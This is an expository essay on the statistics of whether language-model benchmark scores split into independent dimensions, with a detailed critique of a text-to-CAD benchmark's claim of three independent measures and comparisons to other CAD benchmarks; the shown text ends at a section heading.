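# Do language model benchmark scores split into independent dimensions?

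## What it means for scores to be independent

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside testers run many models on many benchmarks and collect the results in a score table, with one row per model and one column per benchmark or measure. Columns can come from different benchmarks, such as a mathematics test and a coding test, or from grading the same output in several ways, such as whether a program runs and whether its result is correct. Anyone using the table has to judge how many different things it measures. If the models that do well in one column nearly always do well in the rest, the columns share a dimension, meaning a direction along which models differ, and one number per model keeps most of the information. Two columns are independent if a model's score in one doesn't help predict its score in the other.

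Published answers seem to conflict. *Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reported that models' results in computer-aided design (CAD) split into "three largely independent dimensions": whether the code runs, how precise the shape is, and how well the model understood the design. But studies of large score tables mostly find a single strong dimension behind nearly all benchmarks, as the research organisation Epoch AI did in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

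### Four claims under one word

Part of the conflict comes from the word "independent" itself. Applied to two measures, it may stand for any of these claims:

- Different leaders: the model that scores highest on one measure is not the model that scores highest on the other.
- Weak correlation: across all the models, a high score on one measure goes only loosely with a high score on the other.
- Trade-off: models with higher scores on one measure tend to have lower scores on the other.
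- Separate causes: a developer could improve one score without moving the other.

The score table shows whether the leaders differ. Weak correlation and trade-offs are properties of a population of models, so identifying them requires a statistic computed over many models. Showing that scores have separate causes requires an experiment, or at least a record of what happened when somebody changed the training. Independence in the strict sense is the extreme case of weak correlation. It excludes a trade-off, because if a high score on one measure predicts a low score on the other, the two scores carry information about each other.

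Two measures can correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. Across a whole school, children's height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both grow with age, but giving a child extra milk to help them grow would not teach them more words. Two tests of the same ability can also correlate weakly because one is so noisy that it hardly measures anything.

### Correlation and rank correlation

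The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to +1. To compute it, we convert each score to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average for that measure, multiply each model's two converted scores, and average the products over all models. Models that are above average on both measures, or below average on both, raise r, while models that are high on one and low on the other lower it. The square of r is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so even an r of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained.

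Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, not the size of the gaps between their scores. Spearman's version computes r on the models' ranks instead of their scores. Kendall's version is the share of model pairs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

Four invented models are enough to show how these numbers relate to the claims above.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
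|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 74 | 61 | 30 |
| B | 76 | 79 | 40 | 62 |
| C | 55 | 52 | 70 | 55 |
| D | 30 | 35 | 49 | 48 |
| Correlation with Test 1 | | 0.98 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Spearman correlation with Test 1 | | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

Tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.98 even though they have different leaders. Models A and B swap places at the top, but both score far above C and D on each test, and that gap largely determines the correlation. A change of leader therefore doesn't show that two tests are independent.

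Scores on Test 3 are not correlated with scores on Test 1. The model that leads on Test 1 comes second on Test 3, and the runner-up on Test 1 comes last.

Model A leads on Test 1 and comes last on Test 4. In a table this small, that hints at a trade-off between the tests, although writers like to cite such contrasts as proof of independence. If the tests were independent, A would have one chance in four of coming last on Test 4 and the same chance of coming first. The other three models keep the same order on both tests, which gives the highest Spearman correlation possible when the leader drops to last, and the correlation is still negative. With n models, that maximum is 1 − 6/(n + 1), which is −0.2 for four models, +0.25 for seven and about +0.63 for fifteen. Noise is the other obvious explanation, and running the test again is the way to tell.

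Tests can rank models differently because they measure different things or because their scores are noisy, and a recent comparison of persuasion tests has examples of both. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models, and seven different models came first. One model, Claude Fable 5.1, came first on two tests and last on another. It ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion and in the bottom two on all three of the reliable tests of manipulation. It scored low on manipulation because it declined most of those tasks and a refusal scored zero, not because of noise. Another of the nine tests, a debate in which the model argues for a wrong answer, was noisy, because its scores correlated at only 0.43 with those from a repeat run.

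A weak correlation between two tests can be partly due to noise, because the tests' reliability limits how strongly they can correlate. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where a test's reliability is its correlation with an equivalent version of itself. For example, if two tests with reliabilities of 0.5 correlate at 0.4, the correction estimates that they would correlate at 0.8 without noise. When Dementaviciute and colleagues applied the correction to their eight reliable tests, the mean Spearman correlation rose only from 0.25 to 0.29, so noise explains little of the disagreement among those tests.

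The choice of coefficient also affects how independent two measures appear. The same eight numbers for Tests 1 and 2 in the invented table give an r of 0.98, a Spearman correlation of 0.80 and a Kendall correlation of 0.67. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared r with Kendall's coefficient over many pairs of real benchmarks and found r higher by roughly 0.2, so it is a mistake to use one threshold for both. For scale, the median Spearman correlation across the 17 benchmarks in Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* is 0.73. None of these coefficients detects every kind of relation. If mid-sized models did best on some measure while small and large ones did equally badly, the measure's correlation with size could be zero even though size predicted the score well.

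### From pairs to dimensions

A table of scores on 20 benchmarks has 190 pairs of benchmarks, too many to compare one at a time. Principal component analysis summarizes how the scores vary together. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The second captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on until none is left. People who speak of one dominant dimension usually mean that the first component accounts for a large share of the variation and that its weights are all positive.

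In the simplest case there is a formula for how large that share should be. Take k scores, rescale each to a variance of 1, and suppose that every pair correlates at the same positive r. The total variance is k. The first component weights all the scores equally, and its variance is 1 + (k − 1)r: one unit for a score itself, plus r for each of the others. Its share of the total is therefore

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

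If three scores all correlate at 0.5, the first component holds (1 + 2 × 0.5)/3, or 67%, of the variation. At r = 0.2 the share is 47%, and at r = 0 it is still 33%, because three uncorrelated scores each account for a third of the variation. As the number of scores, k, grows, the share falls towards r, so 20 scores that correlate at 0.5 give only about 53%. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, over 4,576 models. The first component held 75.6% of the variation, the share that six equally correlated scores would give at r = 0.71. The actual correlations were far from equal, with one pair at 0.96 and another at 0.32.

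The formula partly resolves the apparent conflict between the two findings. At r = 0.5, the first of three components accounts for two thirds of the variation, and the other two account for a sixth each. The variation outside the first component is easily enough for different models to lead on different measures.

Principal components are uncorrelated with one another by construction, whatever the data. The second component describes variation in scores that the first does not account for. Because this procedure always produces uncorrelated components, their lack of correlation is not evidence either way about whether two abilities are independent.

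Factor analysis avoids this by treating each score as a mixture of a few hidden factors, shared between tests, plus a remainder specific to the test. The analyst chooses the number of factors, often using a rule that balances fit against simplicity, and the method estimates how strongly each test depends on each factor. The analyst can also allow the factors to correlate. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) did so in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, using 29 models and 27 tasks. The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, yet three factors described them better than one: comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. These factors correlated at 0.22 to 0.51. A table of scores can therefore have three dimensions that are not independent, and both "capability is not one thing" and "good models tend to be good at everything" can be fair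 descriptions of it. The statistical fit was somewhat poor, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledged, and I would not put much weight on the exact number of factors.

Parallel analysis tests whether a component is larger than chance would likely produce. The analyst generates many random tables of the same shape, with no relations between the columns, runs the same analysis on each, and keeps only the real components that are larger than nearly all of their random counterparts. This matters because chance can produce large components in small tables. For example, two unrelated measures of seven models will have an average correlation of about 0.34 in absolute value, so the first component will hold about 67% of the variation on average, instead of the true 50%. When Epoch AI applied the test to its own table, one component was far larger than its random counterparts, a second was borderline,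 and the rest were consistent with noise.

None of these methods can establish what causes the scores. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower it as a whole. In the "contingent" one, there are many abilities that each need separate work, and developers improve them all because customers want models that can do everything. Score tables would look about the same in both cases, so a high correlation does not refute the claim that the scores have separate causes, just as the correlation in the school does not show that milk teaches words.

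### Range restriction

Height and vocabulary are less correlated among children who are all exactly nine years old than among children of different ages, because the age differences that produce the correlation are gone. Statisticians call this range restriction. A correlation changes, and usually weakens, when the sample covers only a narrow range. For example, two measures might correlate at 0.8 across all models, with a straight-line relation and even scatter. If a tester keeps only models within a narrow range on the first measure, so that its standard deviation is half the original, the correlation drops to 0.55, even though the relation between the two measures hasn't changed. At a quarter of the original standard deviation, it drops to 0.32.

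Perlitz and colleagues found this effect in language model benchmarks. Benchmarks agreed less on sets of models with neighbouring ranks than on random sets of the same size, so sample size cannot explain the difference. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between a coding benchmark and a science benchmark over 34 models, but no detectable relation among models from before 2025. The paper attributes this to the earlier models' narrow range of coding scores, 16.8 to 49.0. That explanation is less convincing here, because the later models' range, 42 to 81, is not much wider. There were also only five earlier models, few enough to hide a strong correlation.

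Selection can weaken a correlation, and it can also create an apparent trade-off between unrelated scores. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) simulated 1,000 applicants to a medical school with two almost uncorrelated scores (r = 0.01) and admitted the 20% with the highest sum. Among those admitted, the scores correlated at −0.71, because an applicant with a low score on one measure could get in only with a high score on the other.

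A benchmark paper that tests "leading models" is in effect selecting for overall strength, since that is usually how a model becomes well known. This selection may create trade-offs in the paper's results that don't hold across models in general. Sha and Zhao found a broadly similar effect between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories. Scores on the two correlated at −0.64 in a curated set of 188 models but at about +0.5 across all 4,576. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes, with selection or training style as possible further causes. Whether the two benchmarks trade off therefore depends on which models are compared.

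### What a handful of models can establish

Even without any selection, a correlation from a few models is a rough estimate. The standard way to find its margin of error is to convert r to z = artanh(r), because the standard error of z is close to 1/√(n − 3) for n models, whatever the correlation. For seven models the standard error is 0.5, so an observed correlation of zero has a 95% interval of ±0.98 in z, or about ±0.75 in r.

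| Number of models | 95% interval around an observed correlation of zero |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.96 to +0.96 |
| 7 | −0.75 to +0.75 |
| 15 | −0.51 to +0.51 |
| 29 | −0.37 to +0.37 |
| 100 | −0.20 to +0.20 |

Wang and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models. With so few, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation as strong as the typical one between mainstream benchmarks, or with a severe trade-off. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, about one in ten sets of seven models would show a correlation of zero or below. A claim of independence therefore needs a confidence interval that is narrow and close to zero, not just a failure to find a correlation. Reducing the margin to ±0.2 takes about 97 models. A claim of three independent dimensions needs such an interval for all three pairs.

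Published margins of error do not always include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of models. Dementaviciute and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.00 between persuasion tests among the five models they reached through providers' servers, with an interval of −0.16 to +0.19. That interval shows roughly how much the correlation would vary if the same five models faced other questions, but not how much it would vary with five other models. For all fifteen models, they do give an interval for the choice of models, which runs from 0.00 to 0.50.

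The intervals in the table are also somewhat too narrow for language models, because the formula assumes unrelated cases. Ten versions from one developer share training data and methods, so they provide less information than ten models built separately. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, preferably more, drawn at random from the whole range of quality. That is a sensible minimum for checking that two benchmarks agree, but with ten models the margin around a correlation of zero is still about ±0.63.

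## The CAD benchmark that reported three independent dimensions

A parametric CAD program describes a part by the steps that build it. One of the simplest parts in *Text2CAD-Bench* is a hexagonal block 20 mm high, with a 20 mm hole through the middle and bevelled top edges. In CadQuery, a Python library for such programs, fewer than ten lines of code draw the hexagon, extend it upward, cut the hole and bevel the edges. Running the code produces a solid, which the computer stores as a boundary representation. *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (Mallis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a record of the surfaces, edges and corners that enclose the part. The dimensions stay in the code as numbers, so an engineer can widen the hole by changing one number and running the program again.

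Wang, Meng and colleagues built the benchmark to measure how well language models write this code from a description in ordinary language. Its 600 examples come in four levels. L1 (200 examples) has single basic shapes with simple finishing, like the hexagonal block. L2 (200) combines several shapes, such as a hemisphere with a cross-shaped groove. L3 (100) needs advanced operations such as a loft, which blends one cross-section smoothly into another. The reference programs average 8 lines on L1, 19 on L2 and 71 on L3. L4 (100) covers real-life products, including consumer goods and medical devices. One L4 prompt asks for a desktop cable organiser about 12 cm tall, with three grooves for cables, a rotating tray with six holes and a phone holder tilted at 65 degrees. Such prompts leave many measurements unspecified, so they have no single correct shape.

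Every example has a geometric description of what the part looks like, worded as a layperson might put it, and a sequence description that lists the construction steps in an expert's order. On L3 the geometric descriptions are longer, averaging 429 words against 174, because a curved surface is harder to describe than to construct.

The seven general-purpose models were GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-max, MiniMax M2.1 and GLM 4.7. Wang, Meng and colleagues also ran three specialised CAD models: Text2CAD, CADFusion and Text2CADQuery. When a general-purpose model's program failed, the model received the error message and could retry up to three times. A prompt counted as a failure only if every try failed. The benchmark's executability therefore measures the ability to produce working code with some help from the interpreter. Below, "attempt" means one prompt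 together with its retries.

### How the benchmark scores a design

The invalidity rate is the fraction of attempts that fail. An attempt fails if the code crashes, runs for more than 60 seconds or produces an empty or degenerate shape.

For L1 to L3, two further measures compare the shape with a reference. Chamfer distance starts from 30,000 points sampled on the surface of each shape. If P is the set of points on the model's shape and Q the set on the reference,

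CD(P, Q) = (1/|P|) Σ d(p, Q) + (1/|Q|) Σ d(q, P),

where d(p, Q) is the distance from a point p to the nearest point of Q. The first term is the average distance from the model's surface to the reference, and the second is the average distance back. Both are needed. If the model leaves out a peg, nearly all of its surface still lies on the reference, and only the second term registers the missing part. The benchmark scales each shape to fit a box of side 1 and multiplies the result by 1,000, so a distance of 44 means an average gap of about 2% of the box's side in each direction.

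Intersection over union (IoU), or overlap, divides the volume that the two shapes share by the volume that at least one of them fills:

IoU = |V ∩ W| / |V ∪ W|.

The overlap score is 1 for identical shapes in the same position and 0 for shapes that don't touch. If one of two identical blocks is shifted by half its length, the score is 1/3.

These formulas leave open some choices that affect the scores. Because shapes are scaled to a common box, a part with the right shape but the wrong size isn't penalized, while a correct part lying on its side loses points. *ExpConCAD* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares each shape with 24 rotated copies of the reference and keeps the best match, because a loose description rarely says which way a part should face. *Arko-T* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026), whose team shares several members with the benchmark's, aligned the shapes before comparing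 them and squared the distances. GPT-5.2's overlap on L1 with geometric prompts was 0.80 in that run, against 0.59 in the original. The runs also differed in other ways, so alignment may not explain the whole difference, but a model's "geometric precision" clearly depends on how it is measured.

In L4, a judge model, GLM-4.6V, scores each finished design from eight pictures, without comparing it to a reference. It answers five questions on a scale of 0 to 10, about overall, external, functional, extended and detail features. It also gives a score called "Overall", for geometric similarity to the intended design. Three annotators with engineering backgrounds rescored a subset from the same pictures, without knowing which model had made each design. Wang, Meng and colleagues describe the human ratings as consistent with the judge's, but give no coefficient for the agreement. They also found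 no sign that the judge favoured GLM 4.7, a model from the same family.

A coefficient would have helped, because a judge model's agreement with people can depend even on the camera angle. Liu and colleagues had five CAD users rate 50 designs and compared their ratings with a judge model's. The Spearman correlation was 0.71 when the judge received the usual three straight-on views and 0.84 when it received two diagonal ones.

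### Results on standard parts

The table gives the results for geometric prompts on the easiest and hardest of the levels with reference shapes. Overlap is an average over the designs that ran.

| Model | L1: ran | L1: overlap | L3: ran | L3: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 0.59 | 32% | 0.23 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 80% | 0.54 | 30% | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87% | 0.54 | 31% | 0.17 |
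| Qwen3-max | 79% | 0.40 | 8% | 0.07 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 75% | 0.45 | 9% | 0.26 |
| GLM 4.7 | 86% | 0.44 | 17% | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 0.44 | 87% | 0.20 |
| Text2CAD | 89% | 0.08 | 98% | 0.04 |
| CADFusion | 40% | 0.03 | 47% | 0.03 |
| Text2CADQuery | 56% | 0.07 | 20% | 0.02 |

The general-purpose models handled basic parts but mostly failed on advanced ones. GPT-5.2 had the smallest Chamfer distance on L1 with both kinds of prompt. Geometric prompts generally worked better on L1 and L2, but on L3 several models, including GPT-5.2, produced parts closer to the reference when the prompt listed the steps.

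Text2CAD is the most striking case. It is an earlier model, not part of the benchmark despite its name, and the paper *Text2CAD* introduced it with about 660,000 written descriptions of 170,000 CAD models. It almost always produces a valid solid, but the solid almost never resembles the request. On L3, its code ran 98% of the time, with an overlap of 0.04. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on 200 hard descriptions they chose. None of Text2CAD's outputs failed, but a judge model gave them an average of 1.88 out of 10.

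Part of this reliability may come from the software around the model. *Pointer-CAD* (2026) points out that Text2CAD's original invalidity rate covered only outputs that were well formed after an automatic clean-up, and Wang, Meng and colleagues ran the specialised models with their default settings. Whatever the source of its reliability, Text2CAD has high executability and almost no precision, which is the benchmark's best evidence that a system can have one without the other. This one case doesn't show how often that happens, because executability and precision could still be strongly correlated among the other systems.

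For geometric prompts, executability and overlap correlate across the seven general-purpose models at +0.56 on L1, −0.13 on L2 and +0.09 on L3. With only seven models, these values are compatible with independence, but also with a wide range of other correlations. Wang, Xi and colleagues reran L1 and L2 on eight models, most of them newer and one their own Arko-T, and found positive correlations for each level and prompt style, ranging from +0.49 to +0.80. This pair of measures, which looks the most independent in the original data, therefore looks less independent in the rerun.

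Some of the original L2 numbers are also suspect. GLM 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash have exactly the same distance (88.57) and overlap (0.35) for geometric prompts. Gemini's invalidity rate is 12.8% on both L2 and L3 with geometric prompts, and 16.8% on both L1 and L2 with sequence prompts. In the text, Wang, Meng and colleagues also give 88.57 as Gemini's L2 distance for sequence prompts, but their table gives 105.47. A copying error is a much more likely explanation than coincidence. The claim of three dimensions is based on the L4 results, which come from a separate table without such repeats.

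### The case for three dimensions

Wang, Meng and colleagues call the three dimensions code executability, geometric precision and understanding of design intent. Gemini 3 Flash had by far the lowest invalidity rate on L4, at 17%, but scored among the lowest on the feature questions. MiniMax had the highest invalidity rate, 81%, but the best scores on three of the five questions. GPT-5.2, which was the most precise on the standard parts, did not lead on L4. Since no model was best at everything, they conclude that "optimizing for one dimension does not transfer to others" and that developers will have to work on all of them together.

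The observations show that different models lead on different scores, which is the weakest sense in which people call scores independent. The conclusion is that the scores have separate causes, which is the strongest sense. The benchmark doesn't test this, because no model was trained to improve one score while the others were measured. The L4 table can still show whether the scores are correlated, which would test independence in an intermediate sense.

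The second dimension also changes meaning. In the L4 results it is the judge's "Overall" score, an impression formed from pictures. In the discussion it becomes "geometric precision", with GPT-5.2's Chamfer distances on other parts as the evidence. These measures are related but different, so a claim of independence could be true of only one of them.

Wang, Meng and colleagues wrongly state in their discussion that GPT-5.2 "scores lowest on L4". In their table, its average over the five questions is 4.02, which ranks fourth of the seven models. It has the highest score on overall features (5.05) and the lowest on external features (3.27). GPT-5.2 is still a fair example of a model that leads on simple parts but not on products, though the contrast is much milder than the discussion suggests.

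### Correlations in the L4 results

In the next table, the feature score is the plain average of the five questions. The last column is that score multiplied by the share of attempts that ran, which is the same as giving each failed attempt a zero.

| Model | Ran | "Overall" similarity | Feature score, successful outputs | Feature score per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1 | 19% | 7.13 | 4.53 | 0.86 |
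| GLM 4.7 | 50% | 7.02 | 4.44 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-max | 38% | 6.89 | 4.11 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39% | 8.17 | 4.02 | 1.57 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 8.23 | 4.02 | 1.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45% | 8.26 | 3.96 | 1.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 8.20 | 3.73 | 3.10 |

Executability and the feature score on successful outputs correlate at −0.72, which is nearly as strong as the typical positive correlation between mainstream benchmarks. Most of this correlation comes from Gemini and MiniMax, which Wang, Meng and colleagues offer as proof of independence but which instead support a trade-off. One is first in executability and last in feature score, and the other is the reverse. With seven models, those two reversals keep the Spearman correlation at −0.29 or below, even if the other five models rank in the same order on both measures.

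The correlation is weak support for a theory about the underlying abilities, however. Its 95% interval runs from −0.96 to +0.07, so it just includes zero. Leaving out Gemini and MiniMax changes its sign, giving a correlation of +0.55 among the other five models.

The other pairs don't look independent either.

| Pair of L4 measures | Correlation, successful outputs | 95% interval | Correlation, per attempt |
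|---|---|---|---|
| Executability and feature score | −0.72 | −0.96 to +0.07 | +0.99 |
| Executability and "Overall" | +0.45 | −0.46 to +0.90 | +0.99 |
| "Overall" and feature score | −0.76 | −0.96 to −0.02 | +0.96 |

On successful outputs, the first principal component of the three measures accounts for 77% of the variation. With only seven models, that doesn't establish a single dimension, but it is surprisingly high for three dimensions reported as independent.

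The correlation of −0.76 between "Overall" and the feature score is hard to interpret. The same judge gave both scores to the same designs from the same pictures, which should make the correlation more positive. It is negative because the models fall into two groups. GPT-5.2, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini have "Overall" scores of about 8.2, while Qwen, MiniMax and GLM have "Overall" scores of about 7.0 but higher feature scores, and no model falls between the groups. The second group may add the requested details at the expense of the general shape. But two groups are little more than two data points, and the same pattern would appear if the judge had scored two batches of designs differently. Having it rescore all the designs in random order would be an easy way to check.

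The result changes again if "precision" means measured precision on simple parts. Overlap on L1 correlates at +0.76 with the "Overall" score on L4, which is the judged similarity of the shape, and at −0.30 with the feature score. Wang, Meng and colleagues state that precision on L1 to L3 does not predict design quality on L4. That may be true for the features, but overlap on L1 predicts the judged similarity about as well as one ordinary benchmark predicts another, although the interval for that correlation only just excludes zero.

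The five feature questions don't clearly measure one thing either. Scores on the first, about overall features, correlate at −0.11 with the average of the other four. Judged by low correlation, the case for a separate dimension is stronger for that question than for executability. This mostly shows that low correlation across only seven models is weak evidence of a separate dimension.

### Scoring only the designs that ran

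All the quality scores in the benchmark exclude failed attempts, so MiniMax's feature scores cover only the 19% of its designs that ran, while Gemini's cover 83%. If MiniMax attempted each of the 100 L4 examples once, its average comes from 19 designs. If scores for single designs have a standard deviation of two points, that average has a standard error of 0.46, and MiniMax's lead of 0.09 over GLM 4.7 could easily be due to chance.

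Adding more prompts would reduce the noise but not the effect of selection. Suppose that half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and that two models are equally good at design, scoring 5 on easy prompts and 3 on hard ones. One model's code always runs, so it averages 4. The other's code crashes on every hard prompt, so only its easy designs count and it averages 5. The model that is worse at writing code therefore appears to be better at design by one point. Across many models, this selection produces a negative correlation between executability and quality even if the underlying abilities are uncorrelated or mildly positively correlated. The same kind of selection made two unrelated admission scores negatively correlated among the students who got in.

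In L3, for example, MiniMax has the highest overlap of the seven models on geometric prompts, 0.26, but that is an average over only the 9% of its programs that ran. Gemini's 0.20 is an average over 87%. If failed programs count as zero overlap, Gemini has 0.17 and MiniMax 0.02.

Counting failures as zero has a similar effect on the L4 ranking. Gemini moves from last to first, with 3.10 points per attempt, and MiniMax moves from first to last, with 0.86. This score is more relevant to someone who needs a usable part from each request. *Text-to-CAD Benchmark*, the project page for the MUSE benchmark, describes the same rule, under which a design that fails one stage gets zero for every later stage.

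Scoring failures as zero may be too harsh, since a program with an excellent design can crash on a misspelled command. Liu and colleagues instead give each failure the tenth-percentile score among valid outputs. They tested Qwen3.5-27B with plain prompting and with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in steps before it writes the code. Among designs that ran, chain-of-thought averaged 5.18 and plain prompting 4.68. But only 33% of the chain-of-thought designs ran, against 49.5% with plain prompting, and once failures were included, its average was lower, at 3.05 against 3.33. Those averages imply that each failure scored about 2 points. At that score, Gemini still comes first on L4 with 3.44 and MiniMax last with 2.48. MiniMax ties Gemini only if a failed design scores 3.5, nearly as much as Gemini's average working design.

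The per-attempt correlations of +0.96 to +0.99 don't prove that there is a single dimension, because the per-attempt score already includes executability. It multiplies the feature score on successful outputs by the share of attempts that ran. Feature scores range only from 3.73 to 4.53, a factor of about 1.2, while the share that ran varies by a factor of more than four, so executability almost entirely determines the product. The same seven models and designs give a correlation of −0.72 under one scoring rule and +0.99 under the other, and neither figure measures how writing code that runs relates to understanding a design.

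### The survivorship caveat

Wang, Meng and colleagues discuss this bias in connection with a different experiment, in which six of the models wrote command sequences, an older and more restricted CAD format, instead of CadQuery. DeepSeek's invalidity rate on L1 with geometric prompts rose from 13.3% to 67.3%, yet its overlap improved from 0.54 to 0.71. They explain that the higher failure rate leaves only "the easiest surviving cases", and warn against taking such numbers as evidence in favor of command sequences.

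They describe the affected results as "a few cells". In 10 of the 24 comparisons between the two formats, the distance improved while more programs failed. Overlap also improved in six of those 10.

They reply that the main conclusion still holds because command sequences had both more failures and worse shapes in most comparisons. Their strongest case is Claude on L2 with geometric prompts. Its invalidity rate fell from 43.7% to 38.0%, so the surviving cases should have been no easier, but its overlap still dropped from 0.48 to 0.22. This is a good reply for the comparison of formats. Survivorship raises the measured score of the format that fails more often, so if that format still scores worse, the true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

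On L4 the bias works the other way. Wang, Meng and colleagues claim that models with poor executability can be excellent at design, but survivorship bias would make such models look excellent. They advise throughout that quality scores be read together with the invalidity rate, but they don't apply this caveat when they describe MiniMax's few successful outputs as capturing the requested features "exceptionally well". Mallis and colleagues note that the field usually reports invalidity rates separately from distance and overlap, so each method's average covers its own subset of the tasks.

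### What matched subsets would add

Wang, Meng and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks use matched subsets, comparing two models only on the prompts that both completed. A model then gains nothing by failing on the hard prompts.

*MIRAGE-CAD* (2026) compares two ways of building a part from an existing CAD file. One method retrieved the construction plan of a similar part from its training data, and the other generated a new plan. The score measured how much of the original and rebuilt surfaces matched to within 1% of the part's diagonal. On the 1,330 parts where both methods produced a measurable shape, the generating method scored higher on 982, lower on 347, and tied on one. Over all 2,923 parts, with failures scored as zero, retrieval did better because it produced a measurable shape for all but one part, while the generating method did so for fewer than half.

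Scores from retrieval, the more reliable method, can be used to compare the difficulty of the parts. Its median score was 0.111 on the parts that both methods completed and 0.105 on those that only retrieval completed. The parts that both completed were easier, but the difference was only about 14% of the gap between the methods, so the generating method's advantage in fidelity looks mostly real. The effect was larger in a second comparison in *MIRAGE-CAD*. CAD-Recode, a specialised model that reconstructs parts from scanned points, had a median distance of 0.186 on all the parts it completed and 0.117 on those that a weaker system also completed. The size of the effect evidently varies, so it has to be measured in each case.

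Gemini's L4 scores on individual designs could show whether MiniMax's higher L4 average comes from completing easier prompts. If Gemini completed all 19 of the prompts that MiniMax did, and averaged 4.53 on those and 3.50 on the other 64 it completed, it would match MiniMax on the shared prompts. A difference of about one point between easier and harder prompts would then explain MiniMax's entire advantage. If Gemini instead averaged 3.7 on both groups, the advantage would be real, and the case for design understanding as a separate ability would be stronger than it is now. The published averages can't distinguish these possibilities.

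Comparing all seven models only on prompts they all completed is hardly feasible. Those are at most 19% of the prompts, and would be less than 1% if the models' failures were unrelated. Comparing the models two at a time keeps more of the data, but each pair then has its own set of prompts, and the results may not produce a consistent ranking. The alternative is to estimate each prompt's difficulty and each model's ability together. This would correct for the choice of prompts, but not reduce the margin of error that comes from having only seven models.

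## Other benchmarks that grade one output in several ways

*Text2CAD-Bench* tested only seven general-purpose models, too few to show whether its measures are independent. Newer benchmarks make the same comparison with other models and parts. In most of them, different models lead on different measures, but models that score higher on one measure still tend to score higher on the others. The exceptions are mostly specialised models and models whose code rarely runs.

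### Nine models on industrial parts

*RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,745 tasks based on factory-automation parts. Each task's input was a written description (568 tasks), an engineering drawing (236), a product photograph (568) or a rendered image (373). The models wrote Python code for FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program.

The benchmark has four measures. Executability and solid overlap mean the same as before, except that the software first rotates and rescales each design to fit the reference. Surface overlap applies the same ratio only to the small cells that the surface passes through, so it is stricter about thin walls and fine details. For the fourth measure, a judge model, Kimi K2.6, compares pictures of the design with the original input, or with the matching photograph if the input was text. It does not receive the reference shape. The last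 three columns below cover only the designs that ran.

| Model | Ran | Solid overlap | Surface overlap | Judge (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 0.383 | 0.139 | 73.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 0.408 | 0.143 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 0.429 | 0.158 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.380 | 0.134 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80% | 0.359 | 0.113 | 56.3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43% | 0.377 | 0.133 | 59.6 |
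| Kimi K3 | 34% | 0.448 | 0.166 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33% | 0.289 | 0.100 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21% | 0.283 | 0.089 | 34.2 |

Of the four measures, GPT-5.5 leads on executability and judge score, and Kimi K3 leads on both kinds of overlap. Li and colleagues conclude that the measures "separate in practice" and should not be combined into one score.

Across the nine models, the three measures are positively correlated: +0.50 between executability and solid overlap, +0.67 between executability and the judge score, and +0.93 between solid overlap and the judge score. Their first principal component accounts for 81% of their variation. With nine models, the 95% interval for the +0.50 correlation is wide, from −0.25 to +0.87, but the interval for the +0.93 correlation runs from +0.71 to +0.99. The judge score and solid overlap agree this closely even though they are based on different evidence.

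On 25 assemblies of several parts, solid overlap and judge score correlate at only +0.07 across the six models tested on their own. With so few models, the interval runs from −0.79 to +0.83, and some of the models' averages cover as few as 13 designs. A weaker relation is still plausible, because a picture can look right even when the components don't fit together.

Which model ranks first is less stable than the correlations. *VisCAD* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same team, lists the same executability and solid overlap for these nine models on the same parts, but different judge scores. GPT-5.5's score on engineering drawings is 51.6 instead of 79.8. Copying errors may be part of the reason, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have the same judge score on text, 60.8809. With the second set of scores, GPT-5.5 drops from first to fourth on the judge's average and Gemini moves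 into first. Yet the judge score's correlation with solid overlap only changes from +0.93 to +0.97, and with executability from +0.67 to +0.65.

### How a narrower range changes the result

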